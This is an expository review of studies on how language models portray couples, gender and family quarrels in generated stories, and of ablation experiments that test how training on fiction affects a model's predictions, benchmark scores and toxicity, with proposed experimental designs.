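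In a product, the user's wish arguably matters most. A woman who wants a love story for her wife's birthday isn't helped by a model that gets the proportions right over a thousand stories. With an open prompt, though, the model doesn't know what the user has in mind, so it has to ask or guess. Each user also sees only one story, so the lack of variety shows up only across users, as when a teacher reads thirty stories that pupils wrote with the same model.

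Rios-Sialer mentions two possible standards for the gender of a sitcom's protagonist: equal shares for men and women, or the split in a large collection of existing sitcoms. A researcher who chooses equal shares is taking a view about who deserves to appear in stories, and can defend it without claiming that the model is inaccurate. The target also depends on how many categories the researcher uses. If couples are divided into different-sex and same-sex, the target for same-sex couples is 50 per cent, but with the three categories in the table it is 67 per cent.

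### Characters without a gender

Lucy and Bamman (2021) studied gender in stories by GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. According to *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026), the study found that the stories described female characters mainly by their appearance and associated male characters with power. Newer models often give a character no gender, which makes the stories harder to code.

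Finkley and colleagues studied this with talking animals, whose gender a prompt can easily leave open. They gave six models the start of a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, and asked for up to three more sentences. The prompts combined seven animals with four places (a river, a farm, a kitchen and a shop), and the researchers sampled each combination 50 times at each temperature, producing 23,800 stories in total. A program worked out which pronouns referred to the animal. It scored an average of 0.95 out of 1 on 200 stories that the researchers labelled by hand.

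They compared the results with an earlier survey in which 1,327 people completed nearly the same story. The people's version always mentioned the river, so the models' river stories make the fairest comparison. The last column below shows what share of the gendered animals were masculine, calculated from the published percentages.

| Stories | Feminine | Masculine | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine share of gendered animals |
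|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, river | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% | 75% |
| Six models, river | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% | 92% |
| Six models, all places | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% | 95% |

In the river stories, the models wrote fewer masculine animals than people did. They look more biased only because feminine animals fell from 13.4 per cent in people's stories to 2.8 per cent in the models'. That is a drop by a factor of just under five, while Finkley and colleagues report a factor of six because they use the stories from all four places. With either figure, their main point holds that the models, by leaving more animals without a gender, cut the number of females far more than the number of males.

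The models varied widely in how they gendered animals. GPT-5.1 made 65.2 per cent of its animals masculine, compared with 40.2 per cent for GPT-4o, an older model from the same company. OLMo 3 left 85.3 per cent without a gender. Mistral Medium wrote only nine feminine animals in 4,200 stories, all of them cats. The human figures are also limited, because the respondents were readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism site, who had volunteered for a chance to win merchandise.

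None of these stories is about a couple, but love stories raise the same problem when a model writes only "they" or "her partner". In a sample of 100 couples, 60 might be unclear, 39 might be a man and a woman, and one might be two men. A researcher could then truthfully report that 39 per cent of the couples are heterosexual, or that 97.5 per cent of the identifiable ones are, so readers need both figures.

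### Beguš's comparison of people and models

The best-known comparison of couples in human and model-written stories, *Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023), draws on Ovid's version of the Pygmalion myth, in which a sculptor falls in love with his own statue. Beguš wrote two prompts, neither of which specified any character's gender. In prompt 1, a human creates an artificial human and falls in love with it. In prompt 2, one human creates it and another falls in love with it. In June 2019, 250 Americans on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk each continued one of the stories. In March 2023, Beguš gave the same prompts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and collected 20 stories per prompt from each model.

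Same-sex relationships appeared in 7.3 per cent of the human stories, 10 of GPT-4's 40 (25 per cent) and none of GPT-3.5's. The Wilson interval is about 14 to 40 per cent for GPT-4 and about 5 to 11 per cent for the human stories, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between them. GPT-3.5's zero is less informative because its interval extends to 9 per cent, and so includes the human figure. Many of GPT-3.5's characters also had no gender, so nobody could have counted them as part of a same-sex couple.

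GPT-4 wrote two same-sex relationships in 20 stories when the prompt made the creator the lover too, and eight in 20 when the prompt made them different people. Only one of the ten was between two men. Beguš notes that literature based on the myth hardly ever goes beyond hinting at a same-sex relationship, so GPT-4 wrote more of them than one would expect from either published fiction or people given the same prompt.

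Women were also the creators in 21 of GPT-4's 40 stories (52.5 per cent), compared with 10 per cent of the human ones. Across both models, female characters outnumbered male ones by 76 to 57, whereas Lucy and Bamman had found more men than women in GPT-3's stories. Descriptions of the characters changed less. The models called female artificial humans beautiful 19 times and male ones three times, though they mentioned intelligence 21 times for each sex.

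The comparison has several weaknesses. People answered a long questionnaire about their characters after writing, and the models did not, so the human data may include details that the stories left out. Half of the models' stories came from a shared browser window, and one of GPT-4's reused the characters of the story before it. The 40 stories are therefore not fully independent, and the intervals understate the uncertainty. The most important weakness is that one partner in every couple is an artificial human. The study shows who falls in love with a robot in GPT-4's stories, but it is only indirect evidence of how GPT-4 pairs people with each other.

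GPT-4's stories had more varied couples than people's stories did, but much less varied plots. Beguš found that all of GPT-4's stories followed roughly the same outline. An inventor in a faraway city builds a perfect companion, they fall in love, society disapproves, a twist threatens them, and the story ends with the message that love knows no boundaries. The crowdworkers wrote about loneliness in 25 stories and about grief in 11, while Beguš found neither theme in the models' stories. In May 2024 she collected another 50 stories from Llama 3 70B and could hardly distinguish them from GPT-4's.

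Beguš told Pohl, a writer at UC Berkeley, that developers' choices can override the values in a model's training data. Her stories are consistent with this explanation but can't be used to test it.

### The nurse called Sarah

Rios-Sialer's experiment produced almost the opposite result. He asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a very brief, realistic love story about a nurse, with named characters, and collected 201 answers. He then had three other language models (Claude Opus, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) classify the gender of the nurse and of the couple, and averaged the results.

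The couple were a man and a woman in 99 per cent of the stories, and no judge found a same-sex couple in any of them. The judges identified the nurse as a woman, almost always named Sarah, in 73 per cent of the stories and as a man in under 2 per cent. The nurse's gender was unclear in the rest.

To test whether Claude could write about same-sex couples, Rios-Sialer supplied the beginning of the story. When it began "At the altar, the nurse and his partner", about 20 per cent of the couples were of the same sex. The share was about 3 per cent when the opening stopped at "the nurse and", and under 1 per cent with "her partner". So Claude could write about same-sex couples, but seldom did unless the opening made the nurse a man. Some of the stories that began with "his partner" still made the nurse a woman. One of them turns out to be about a man called Marcus who is in love with a nurse called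 Sarah.

The standard matters here as well. Most nurses are women and most couples are a man and a woman, so a researcher who compares the stories with the population might excuse each of them individually. The complete set is harder to excuse. If, say, one couple in fifty should be of the same sex, the chance of finding none in 201 stories is

$$0.98^{201} \approx 0.017$$

or under 2 per cent. A model that always depicts the most common couple doesn't reflect the population, because the population also contains the others.

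These results come from one prompt and one fairly small model. The judges scored only gender, so their figures show that the couples were nearly identical in that respect but don't measure how similar the plots were.

### Why the two results can both be true

GPT-4 wrote 10 same-sex couples in 40 stories, and Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote none in 201. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the experiments differ in so many ways that the results don't contradict each other.

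The prompts suit different stories. Love between a human and an artificial human is already unconventional, and most of the models' stories used it as a symbol of social progress. A same-sex couple fits that theme easily. Rios-Sialer asked for a realistic, grounded story, which may lead a model to write about whatever is most common, and he chose an occupation that most people associate with women. He also asked for only one short paragraph, which left little room to develop an unusual couple. Beguš's own results show that a change to the prompt can have a large effect. GPT-4's rate rose from 10 to 40 per cent when she turned one character into two.

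The models come from different companies, and Beguš's counts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggest that even two versions from one company can differ. Neither study tested the other's model, so their results can't separate the model's effect on the gap from the prompt's.

The two researchers also asked different questions. Beguš compared the share of same-sex couples with the share in people's stories, whereas Rios-Sialer asked how strongly the stories cluster around one default. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If GPT-4's other 30 stories count as a single category, its couples have an effective number of 1.75 out of a possible 2, which is close to an even split. Its plots would score close to 1, because they all follow the same outline. The two studies therefore have similar findings on plots, since both describe models that keep returning to one story.

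A fairly small experiment could show whether the difference comes mainly from the prompts or the models. A researcher would give both prompts to both models, collect 200 stories from each pairing, and have the same coders read them all without knowing their source. If Claude wrote same-sex couples when prompted about artificial humans but not when prompted about nurses, the prompt would be the main cause. If it wrote none for either prompt, the difference would come mainly from the models. A third prompt about two ordinary people, such as "Two people meet on a train and fall in love", would show which result is more typical.

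### Families, quarrels and endings

Studies of couples usually count who is present, but with families it is often more interesting to look at what happens between the members. In *Unequal Voices*, for example, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2026) told Google's Gemma 3 to play a person whose friend asks about plans for the holidays. When the character was a "cis man" (a man whose gender matches his sex at birth), he planned a small gathering with ageing parents and siblings. When the character was a "gay man", he complained that an aunt had asked at Christmas dinner whether his boyfriend was "just a friend".

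Either answer would be unremarkable by itself, so Ghosal and colleagues looked for a pattern across many answers. They used four models and five everyday settings, including a doctor's visit and a conversation at work, and collected 18,600 answers from each model in each setting. They compared three groups of characters: queer characters, those with no stated sexuality or gender identity (such as "man"), and those the prompt explicitly described as not queer (such as "cis man").

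To compare the groups, they had a program sort the answers into topics and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups' topics:

$$\delta = \tfrac12\sum_t P_t\log_2\frac{P_t}{M_t} + \tfrac12\sum_t Q_t\log_2\frac{Q_t}{M_t}, \qquad M_t = \tfrac12(P_t+Q_t)$$

$P_t$ and $Q_t$ are the shares of topic $t$ in the two groups. With base-2 logarithms, the score runs from 0, when the groups discuss the same topics equally often, to 1, when they have no topic in common. If 40 per cent of the gay characters and 10 per cent of the others talked about a family conflict, and the rest of both groups talked about travel, the score would be about 0.09.

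In every model and setting, the topics for queer characters differed significantly from those for the other two groups. Queer characters talked more about discrimination and conflict over their identity, and queer patients' visits to the doctor were disproportionately about sexual health or gender transition. Answers to prompts with "cis man" stayed closer to everyday matters, although that term also names an identity. Naming someone's sexuality in a prompt may still suggest that it is the subject. Letters of recommendation were a partial exception, with many topics common to all three groups.

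Ghosal and colleagues accept that stories about queer people will include more discrimination when the subject calls for it, but they argue that a neutral question about the holidays should bring up much the same topics for everyone. They therefore compare a model's answers for queer characters with its answers for other characters. Comparing the answers with those of real people could lead to a milder verdict. If researchers asked a few hundred gay men about their holiday plans, some would surely mention an awkward relative, and the number who did would help show whether the models exaggerate. The study also uses short role-played conversations, so it shows how a model describes a family in passing rather than how it develops one through a plot.

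Longer stories are better for studying how conflicts develop and end. In StoryScope, Russell and colleagues took 10,272 published short stories from Books3 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash infer a writing prompt from each. Five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote their own versions. The stories averaged almost 5,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash answered 304 questions about each one, such as how explicit its moral is and whether the main character's own choice resolves the plot. The researchers checked 240 of the answers against human judgements and found high average agreement (kappa = 0.84).

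The models tended to write tidy plots with a single thread and to resolve them through the protagonist's choice, and they explained their themes. Human authors moved around more in time and made the protagonists' choices more morally ambiguous. A program given only such features, and none about style, scored 93.2 out of 100 at telling human-written stories from model-written ones.

These tendencies suggest that a model writing about Martin and Ruth would have Martin decide to change, and then have the narrator explain that trust must be earned. A published author would be more likely to leave readers wondering whether Ruth should have opened the door. The model's version fits the reconciliations in the GPT-4o-mini stories that Elkins mentions. When a story states its own moral, coders can much more easily distinguish what it endorses from what it merely depicts.

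StoryScope's design is less suitable for finding a model's default family. If the original story was about two sisters bringing up a nephew, the prompt probably said so, and all five models would have written about two sisters. The comparison with human authors is also slightly uneven, because the authors invented their stories while the models expanded summaries of them. Working from a summary could explain some of the models' tidiness.

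A shared prompt also makes it difficult to say how similar the models are to one another. Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, left out the human stories for the reason just given and reanalysed 51,240 of the models' stories. For each pair of models, he measured how much their stories differed when they had the same prompt ($D_{\text{same}}$) and when they had different prompts on similar subjects ($D_{\text{matched}}$):

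$$\text{RCI} = \frac{D_{\text{matched}} - D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{matched}}}$$

The average was 0.409. For example, if two models' stories on similar subjects differed by 0.40 on his scale, their stories from the same prompt would differ by about 0.24.

That is a substantial effect, but models that follow instructions should write more similar stories when given the same instructions. Sedaghat Payam tried to allow for this by dropping the features most closely related to each prompt, and the result barely changed, at 0.406. This was a weak test, since it removed only about two of the 213 features per prompt. Sedaghat Payam describes the result as a contrast with similar prompts, rather than a tendency the models have regardless of the prompt.

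To find out whether models resolve family quarrels too easily, a researcher would do better to combine an open prompt with Beguš's human comparison. People and models could both continue a sentence such as "They had not spoken since the argument", which doesn't say whether "they" are lovers, sisters, or a father and son. Coders would then record who the characters are, what they argued about, who was at fault, who apologised, and whether they were speaking again at the end. Coders should also note whether the injured person got anything more than an apology. Otherwise, a story in which a father only says sorry would be coded the same way as one in which he pays back the money he took.

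## Comparing models trained with and without fiction

If the fathers and daughters in a model's stories always reconcile, the novels in its training data may be the reason. But advice columns could have the same effect, and so could post-training that rewards comforting answers. Reading more of the model's stories can't show which cause is responsible, because any of them would produce the same stories. A researcher who can afford to train models can test the effect of novels more directly by training one model with them and one without, then checking whether fathers and daughters still reconcile in the second model's stories.

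### What a fair comparison needs

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes one ingredient of a model's training, such as novels, and measures what changes. A researcher can also add novels, or another kind of text such as documents about AI, to a corpus that lacked them. Either way, a difference between the models is weak evidence of the text's effect unless they were otherwise trained the same way.

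Removing the novels makes the corpus smaller, and a model trained on less text tends to predict all kinds of text worse. The researcher should therefore replace the novels with other text, so that both models train on the same number of words. The choice of replacement affects the result. If encyclopaedia articles replace the novels, a difference between the models could come from dialogue, slang or anything else that novels have and encyclopaedias lack, even if it isn't specific to fiction.

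Training also involves chance. A model starts from random numbers and reads its corpus in random order, so two models trained on identical data come out slightly different. Suppose a researcher trains three models with novels and three without, and has each continue the scene at Ruth's door many times. The models trained with novels let Martin in 58, 62 and 66 per cent of the time. The others let him in 52, 55 and 61 per cent of the time. The averages are 62 and 56, which looks like an effect of 6 points. But a researcher who had trained only one model of each kind could have found anything from a rise of 14 points to a fall of 3. The variances within the two groups are 16 and 21, so the standard error of the difference is

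$$\sqrt{\frac{16}{3}+\frac{21}{3}} \approx 3.5$$

With so few runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −4 to 16 points. Because that range includes zero, even a comparison of six models would not show that the novels had any effect.

The last requirement is a held-out test set, which is text the researcher sets aside before training. Without one, the model trained on novels could do well on the test by memorising the answers. The researcher should hold out whole books, and preferably all the books by a given author, because a model that has trained on one chapter of a book can predict the next more easily.

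### BERT with and without novels

Roland and So ran their ablation on BERT, which was originally trained on BookCorpus and Wikipedia. They trained two models with the same settings as the standard version of BERT. The Wiki Model trained on 2 billion words of Wikipedia. The Full Model trained on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels, which they had collected from Smashwords in 2021 to reconstruct BookCorpus. Roland and So decided against training a model on novels alone because it would have learned basic English along with whatever is peculiar to fiction, and the two would have been hard to tell apart.

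Before training, the researchers set aside a tenth of the Wikipedia articles and a tenth of the novels. They drew 100,000 passages from these articles and 50,000 from these novels, each 100 words long. They then hid one word at a time and had each model guess it.

| Test text | Wiki Model, words correct | Full Model, words correct | Wiki Model, loss | Full Model, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 65% | 63% | 1.72 | 1.88 |
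| Novels | 54% | 66% | 2.38 | 1.66 |

The losses are cross-entropy losses, but in a different unit from the bits used earlier to explain the measure. Training programs usually take natural logarithms instead of logarithms to base 2, and the resulting unit is the nat. To convert nats to bits, one divides by the natural logarithm of 2:

$$L_{\text{bits}} = \frac{L_{\text{nats}}}{\ln 2} \approx \frac{L_{\text{nats}}}{0.693}$$

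Roland and So give the difference between the two losses on novels as 0.71 nats, which converts to 1.02 bits per word. They report 1.03, presumably because they converted before rounding. (A difference of 0.714 rounds to 0.71 and converts to 1.03.)

The Wiki Model's loss of 2.38 nats on novels means that it typically gave the correct word a probability of $e^{-2.38}$, or about 9 per cent. The Full Model gave it about 19 per cent. On Wikipedia, the Full Model was worse by 0.16 nats, or 0.23 bits, where one bit corresponds to a factor of two in probability. Swapping a quarter of the encyclopaedia for novels therefore made predictions slightly worse on encyclopaedia articles and much better on novels.

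That result is unsurprising, since training a model on one kind of text generally makes it better at predicting that kind of text. Some of the gain may come from training on other books by the same authors. The test novels were new to both models, but a prolific author on Smashwords could have had one book in the test set and ten in the training data, with the same characters and catchphrases.

The Full Model was worse overall on *Wikipedia*, but it predicted some words there better. Roland and So compared the models' losses on every word in the vocabulary and applied a strict statistical threshold because they were testing so many words at once. About thirty words passed, including the pronouns "you", "she", "her", "he", "him" and "them", the verbs "know" and "want", the noun "eyes", words for possibilities such as "could" and "would", and words common in dialogue such as "say" and "asks".

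Personal names showed the opposite pattern. "Michelle" and "Ronnie" were among the five words on which the Full Model fell furthest behind. Roland and So connect these results by distinguishing a name in an encyclopaedia, which refers to someone outside the text, from a pronoun, which refers to someone the text has already introduced. They conclude that fiction taught the model to keep track of a person through a passage, which a model would need in order to learn who forgave whom.

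The word list supports this, but it would probably look much the same if the extra text had been nonfiction. Forum posts, letters and interviews also often use "you", "know" and "want", which are rare in Wikipedia. Roland and So emphasize that "wouldn't" and "couldn't" appear in the Wikipedia test set only inside quotation marks, and infer that the model had learned a kind of reasoning tied to dialogue. A simpler explanation is that Wikipedia's editors avoid contractions, so these words appear only when an article quotes someone. The list also contains "scorer", "€" and "£1", which are hard to connect with novels. Roland and So report one training run for each model, and their statistical test covers variation between passages, not between runs. Some of the thirty words might not pass the test again if they retrained both models.

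The models also generated sentences. BERT only fills gaps, so each model started with random words and replaced them one at a time, hundreds of times, until they formed sentences. In a sample of fifty sentences, the Wiki Model's were about parliamentary elections, birds' nests, ice hockey and the pop charts. About half of the Full Model's contained dialogue, and another quarter described what a character did or felt. In one, a speaker promises that "when i die, you will be my wife". Another describes a man who puts his arm around a woman while flying a plane.

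Novels supplied a quarter of the Full Model's training text, but about three quarters of the sentences it generated read like fiction. Even with a small sample, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Sentences in novels tend to be shorter than those in encyclopaedias, so novels may have supplied more than a quarter of the training sentences. The procedure for generating sentences also favours common words, which may have widened the gap. Whatever the explanation, a base model given no topic may write about people, and sometimes about couples, if it has trained on enough novels.

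### Couples at moments of crisis

The part of the experiment closest to love and family concerns the passages where novels helped most. For each held-out passage of fiction, Roland and So measured the information gained from training on novels, which one can write as

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{p_{\text{Full}}(w_t)}{p_{\text{Wiki}}(w_t)}$$

where $p(w_t)$ is the probability that a model gives to the hidden word at position $t$. They ranked the passages by this gain and read the highest-ranking one from each author, for up to fifty authors.

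Every passage contained more than one character, and nearly all showed a turning point and included at least one man and one woman. Men slightly outnumbered women. Roland and So argue that the important pattern is how men and women treat each other in a crisis and "exert force or power over each other", which counting them misses.

Their main example comes from Christina Tetreault's romance *The Courage to Love*. Mia, a Hollywood actor, is in hospital after a car accident and tells Sean, who owns a bed and breakfast, to go home and rest. He clenches his jaw, gives in, and says he'll be back with dinner. She is surprised that he came at all. Roland and So read the clenched jaw, which went with aggression earlier in the novel, as fierce protectiveness here, and they say Mia has to infer from Sean's face what he wants. As in the scene at Ruth's door, a man's forcefulness turns out to be love,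 though this scene is milder.

The ranking doesn't show that BERT learned this script from novels. Roland and So picked about fifty passages from the top of a list of 50,000 and did not compare them with ordinary passages from the same books. BookCorpus contains a lot of romance, so a man and a woman may well appear together in most of its passages. If 85 per cent of random passages had both, one would expect 42 or 43 out of any fifty. Their definition of a turning point is also broad, covering sex, violence, first meetings and the discovery of clues. The two people who applied it knew where the passages had come from.

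A high gain can also come from stock phrases that never appear in an encyclopaedia, because the gain is highest where the Full Model predicts a passage well and the Wiki Model predicts it poorly. A model can learn that "clenched his" often precedes "jaw" without learning anything about protective men. To separate learned phrasing from learned ideas, coders could read the top fifty passages mixed with fifty random ones, without knowing which were which. Researchers could also rewrite the top passages in fresh words and check whether the gain remains.

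BERT also differs from current models in ways that could make the effect of fiction either smaller or larger. Removing novels might change a current model less, because its trillions of words of training text include dialogue and quarrelling couples from many other sources, and creative writing makes up only about 2 per cent of open web text, compared with a quarter of the Full Model's corpus. But a current model can process whole chapters, so it might learn plots from novels that BERT could not learn from 100-word passages, which are too short to include both an offence and its forgiveness.

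### Benchmark scores and toxic text

Earlier ablations used bigger models and standard tests. The largest one on fiction arose from a dispute over whether developers should pay Norwegian rights-holders to train models on their books. The Ministry of Culture instructed the National Library to measure what the books contributed. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) report that adding fiction lowered a model's total score by 1.40 per cent, while adding nonfiction books raised it by 3.22 per cent and newspapers by 6.37 per cent.

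Researchers started with a model of 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), trained on 40 billion words that included no publishers' books or newspapers. They then trained copies of it for another 10,000 steps, each on a different set of added texts. One copy trained on 117,319 works of fiction and another on 359,979 works of nonfiction. The tests covered 28 tasks, grouped into nine skills.

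| Skill | Before | After fiction | After nonfiction books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 69.5 | 74.2 | 76.3 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 | 56.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 33.7 | 31.8 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 39.9 | 41.4 | 40.7 |
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 41.2 | 52.5 |
| Summarisation | 32.5 | 28.4 | 29.5 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 37.3 | 38.9 |
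| Variation and readability | 59.7 | 64.3 | 60.1 |
| Total | 414.0 | 408.2 | 427.4 |

The published figure of −1.40 per cent compares the fiction copy with the original model, which had 10,000 fewer steps of training. Comparing the two copies with each other is fairer. Scores for reading comprehension, summarisation and translation fell in both copies, so fiction probably did not cause those losses. The nonfiction copy's lead of 19.2 points comes entirely from two skills. It was 11.3 points ahead in Norwegian language, which covers skills such as comma placement, grammar correction and idioms, and 8.5 points ahead in fairness and truthfulness. The fiction copy was slightly ahead on the other seven skills combined.

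Even this comparison isn't quite equal. There were 5.3 billion words of fiction and 12.4 billion of nonfiction, so in the same number of steps the model saw each novel more than twice as often as each nonfiction book. The project trained each copy of the model once. The score also adds up very different measures, and uses the best result from several prompts for each task. A gap of 1.4 per cent is therefore too small to show that fiction does harm. The copy trained with translated books also scored slightly below the original model, at 409.5, though the paper describes fiction as the only addition with a negative effect.

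Only one of the nine skills, fairness and truthfulness, touches on values. It combines a test of bias about gender, race, religion, age and other attributes with a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A lower score could therefore mean that fiction made the model more prejudiced, or only more likely to repeat misconceptions. The copy trained on newspapers scored just as badly, at 48.0, which makes it less likely that love stories are the cause.

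The clearest gain from fiction was in variation and readability, which improved by 7.83 per cent. A model scores higher on this measure when it repeats fewer words, writes shorter sentences and uses fewer long words. It could improve on all three without telling more varied love stories.

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) grouped the 22 sources of the Pile, a public text collection, into nine kinds of text. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on the whole collection and nine more models, each without one kind. Removing books reduced toxic output by 6.2 per cent, more than removing any other kind of text.

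A program called Perspective judged which outputs were toxic. Google's Jigsaw group trained it on online forum comments to recognise insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on people's identity. It can't tell depiction from endorsement, so it counts a passage as toxic when a character shouts an insult, even if the narrator despises him. Books were the most profane and sexually explicit text in the Pile, and also scored among the highest on the researchers' measure of quality. The toxicity scores may therefore partly reflect that models trained on books write more like novelists.

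The 6.2 per cent appears to be the average relative change on three tests. The toxicity rate fell from 88.9 to 87.4 for prompts that already contained toxic language, and from 45.4 to 43.5 for harmless prompts. The largest relative change came from prompts about gender, race and religion, where the rate fell from 4.6 to 4.0. These two rates have margins of 0.7 and 0.8, so the result most relevant to prejudice is also the least certain.

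Longpre and colleagues did not replace what they removed, so the model without books trained on 7 per cent less text. A smaller corpus does not by itself reduce toxicity, since removing computer code took out 19 per cent of the text and left toxic output almost unchanged. Removing OpenWeb, a collection of web pages as large as the books, reduced toxic output by 5.2 per cent, so books are not unusual in this respect. The books category also includes nonfiction, so the result doesn't show how much of the reduction from removing books was due to novels. Removing books also made models 1.3 per cent worse at *recognising* toxic language, perhaps because they had seen fewer insults.

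Training a model from scratch is so expensive that some researchers have tried to remove the effect of books from a trained model instead. In *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual training of Llama 2 7B on text from books, adjusting its parameters to make the actual next word less probable. Whenever the model got worse at predicting other text, they trained it normally on that text until it recovered. They stopped once the model predicted real passages only as well as the original model predicted the same passages cut up and shuffled. Books had the broadest influence of the 48 kinds of text they tested. Removing the effect of books hurt 16 abilities more than the average removal did.

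This stopping point probably goes too far for a study of fiction. Even for a model that has never trained on a novel, novels are more predictable than scrambled words. Roland and So's Wiki Model correctly predicted 54 per cent of the hidden words in them because it had learned English. Reversing the training on books may therefore damage what the model would have learned without them. Zhao and colleagues also treated books as a single category, with no separate result for fiction.

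### Fiction and social reasoning

If Elkins is right that novels are unusually rich in motives and misunderstandings, a model trained without novels should do worse on questions about what people want, feel and know. The few results on this are indirect.

Longpre and colleagues found that removing books lowered scores on commonsense questions by 6.5 per cent. Removing medical papers lowered them by 5.9 per cent and removing computer code by 5.8 per cent, though neither contains much about emotions such as jealousy. The Norwegian model trained with fiction scored 0.7 points higher on commonsense reasoning than the one trained with nonfiction, a difference too small to interpret from single runs.

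Social IQA tests social understanding with multiple-choice questions about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. *Domain2Vec* (2025) reports scores for small models trained on six mixtures of the Pile. Models with 106 million parameters scored between 0.339 and 0.356, and models with 290 million scored between 0.364 and 0.374. The best of the larger models was trained only on web pages, without the Pile's book collections. However, each question has three options, so guessing would score 0.333, and scores this close to guessing provide little evidence about how books or other training data affect social understanding.

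Stories designed for the purpose can improve a language model's social reasoning. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024) describes a program that generates stories in which characters know different things, perhaps because one of them has left the room. The researchers further trained five copies of Llama 3.1 8B on such stories. The share of stories that required tracking who knew what differed for each copy, ranging from none to all. Copies trained with a larger share did better on a separate test of the same skill. These stories are artificial puzzles, and the copies had already been through post-training, so the result doesn't carry over to novels. Studies of fiction could still use this design, because an effect that grows step by step with the amount of an ingredient is less likely to come from chance or an accident of the corpus.

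Developers' own tests may give them little reason to keep fiction. Wettig and colleagues trained many small models on different mixtures of data and used the results to predict which mixture would score best on a chosen benchmark. When they aimed for MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, the recommended share of creative writing fell from 1.9 to 0.4 per cent. It fell to 1.0 per cent for HellaSwag, a test of predicting how descriptions of everyday activities continue, and to 0.3 per cent for both benchmarks together. In the mixture for both, academic writing rose from 2.7 to 16.9 per cent. These results cover only two benchmarks, and one with questions about whether a pardon was deserved might lead to a different mixture.

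### An experiment on relationships and values

None of these ablations measured which couples a model writes about, who forgives whom, how family quarrels end, or what a model advises a user like Ruth to do. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of the field, still presents it as a hypothesis that models inherit narrative biases from pretraining. An experiment could directly test whether models inherit the story of the forgiven lover this way.

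The main difficulty is the filler. If the researcher replaces novels with encyclopaedia articles, the result will again mix the effect of fiction with the effect of any text about people. A better design uses three corpora of equal length, which share most of their text and differ in the last tenth:

1. The fiction corpus adds novels and stories.
2. The true-accounts corpus adds memoirs, letters, interviews and forum posts about relationships.
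3. The general corpus adds more of the shared text.

The shared text must contain no fiction, and leaving out book collections isn't enough to ensure that. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) analysed about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open training corpus, and found storytelling spread unevenly across sources, topics and formats. Their program scores passages for features such as conflict, emotion and how far the reader sees events through a character's eyes. A researcher could use it to choose true accounts that contain about as much conflict and emotion as the novels. The program doesn't detect whether a story is invented, so that would need a separate check.

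The number of runs depends on how much models vary by chance. In the invented example at the start of this section, the average variance within a group was 18.5 and the difference was 6 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference, one needs roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 18.5}{6^2} \approx 8$$

runs for each corpus, or 24 models in all. Each of the Norwegian project's two main models trained from scratch on its own data took 50,000 hours of processor time, so 24 of that size would need 1.2 million hours. Models of about a billion parameters are more realistic, with one or two larger ones to check that the result holds.

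The first test would use base models and newly written scenes, so that no model could know the ending. The researcher gives a model the scene up to Martin's apology and compares the probabilities of two continuations:

$$S = \log_2\frac{p(\text{“She let him in”})}{p(\text{“She shut the door”})}$$

Novels may contain a lot of open doors, so the researcher should compute the same score for a scene in which a neighbour returns a ladder. Suppose that after training on fiction, $S$ is 2.0 for Martin and 3.0 for the neighbour, and that after training on true accounts it is 0.5 and 2.5. Martin's score is then 1 bit below the neighbour's after fiction and 2 bits below it after true accounts. This 1-bit difference means that fiction, compared with true accounts, has doubled the odds of the pardon beyond its general effect on doors. Swapping the names would show whether Ruth gets the same benefit when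 she is the jealous one.

In the second test, the models continue open prompts about couples and families. Coders who don't know which corpus each model was trained on record who is in the story, who is at fault and how it ends. The third test concerns values and needs chat models, so every model would first go through identical post-training. The researcher would then ask each one whether Ruth is likely to let Martin in, whether she should, and what it would say to a user in her position.

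Running the first two tests both before and after post-training matters because later training can hide an effect. In the Norwegian project, training the models on the same set of nearly 5,000 instructions narrowed the gap between those trained with and without copyrighted text from 27.9 to 13.0 points. Longpre and colleagues, however, found that further training did not easily erase the effects of choices made in pretraining.

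If the fiction models and the true-accounts models both forgive Martin more often than the general models do, the cause is text about relationships, whether true or fictional. If only the fiction models do, the cause could still be something about novels other than their plots, such as their style. A fourth corpus could test this, with the same number of novels from the same genres and periods, but none in which a partner forgives a jealous pursuit. If models trained on that corpus reject Martin as often as the general models do, the forgiveness scenes caused the difference.

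## Tracing a pattern to fiction, to other text or to later training

Few researchers can train two dozen models to explain one pattern. Researchers usually start with a finished model, notice a pattern, such as that most of its love stories end with a jealous man being forgiven, and then try to find its cause.

The pattern could come from novels or from other text about couples, such as advice columns, and a small amount of that other text may be enough. In *Social Priors* (2026), a model's beliefs about people shifted when documents about people treating one another badly made up 1 per cent of its training tokens. Accounts of misfortunes that were nobody's fault did not have this effect, so gloomy text in general doesn't explain the shift.

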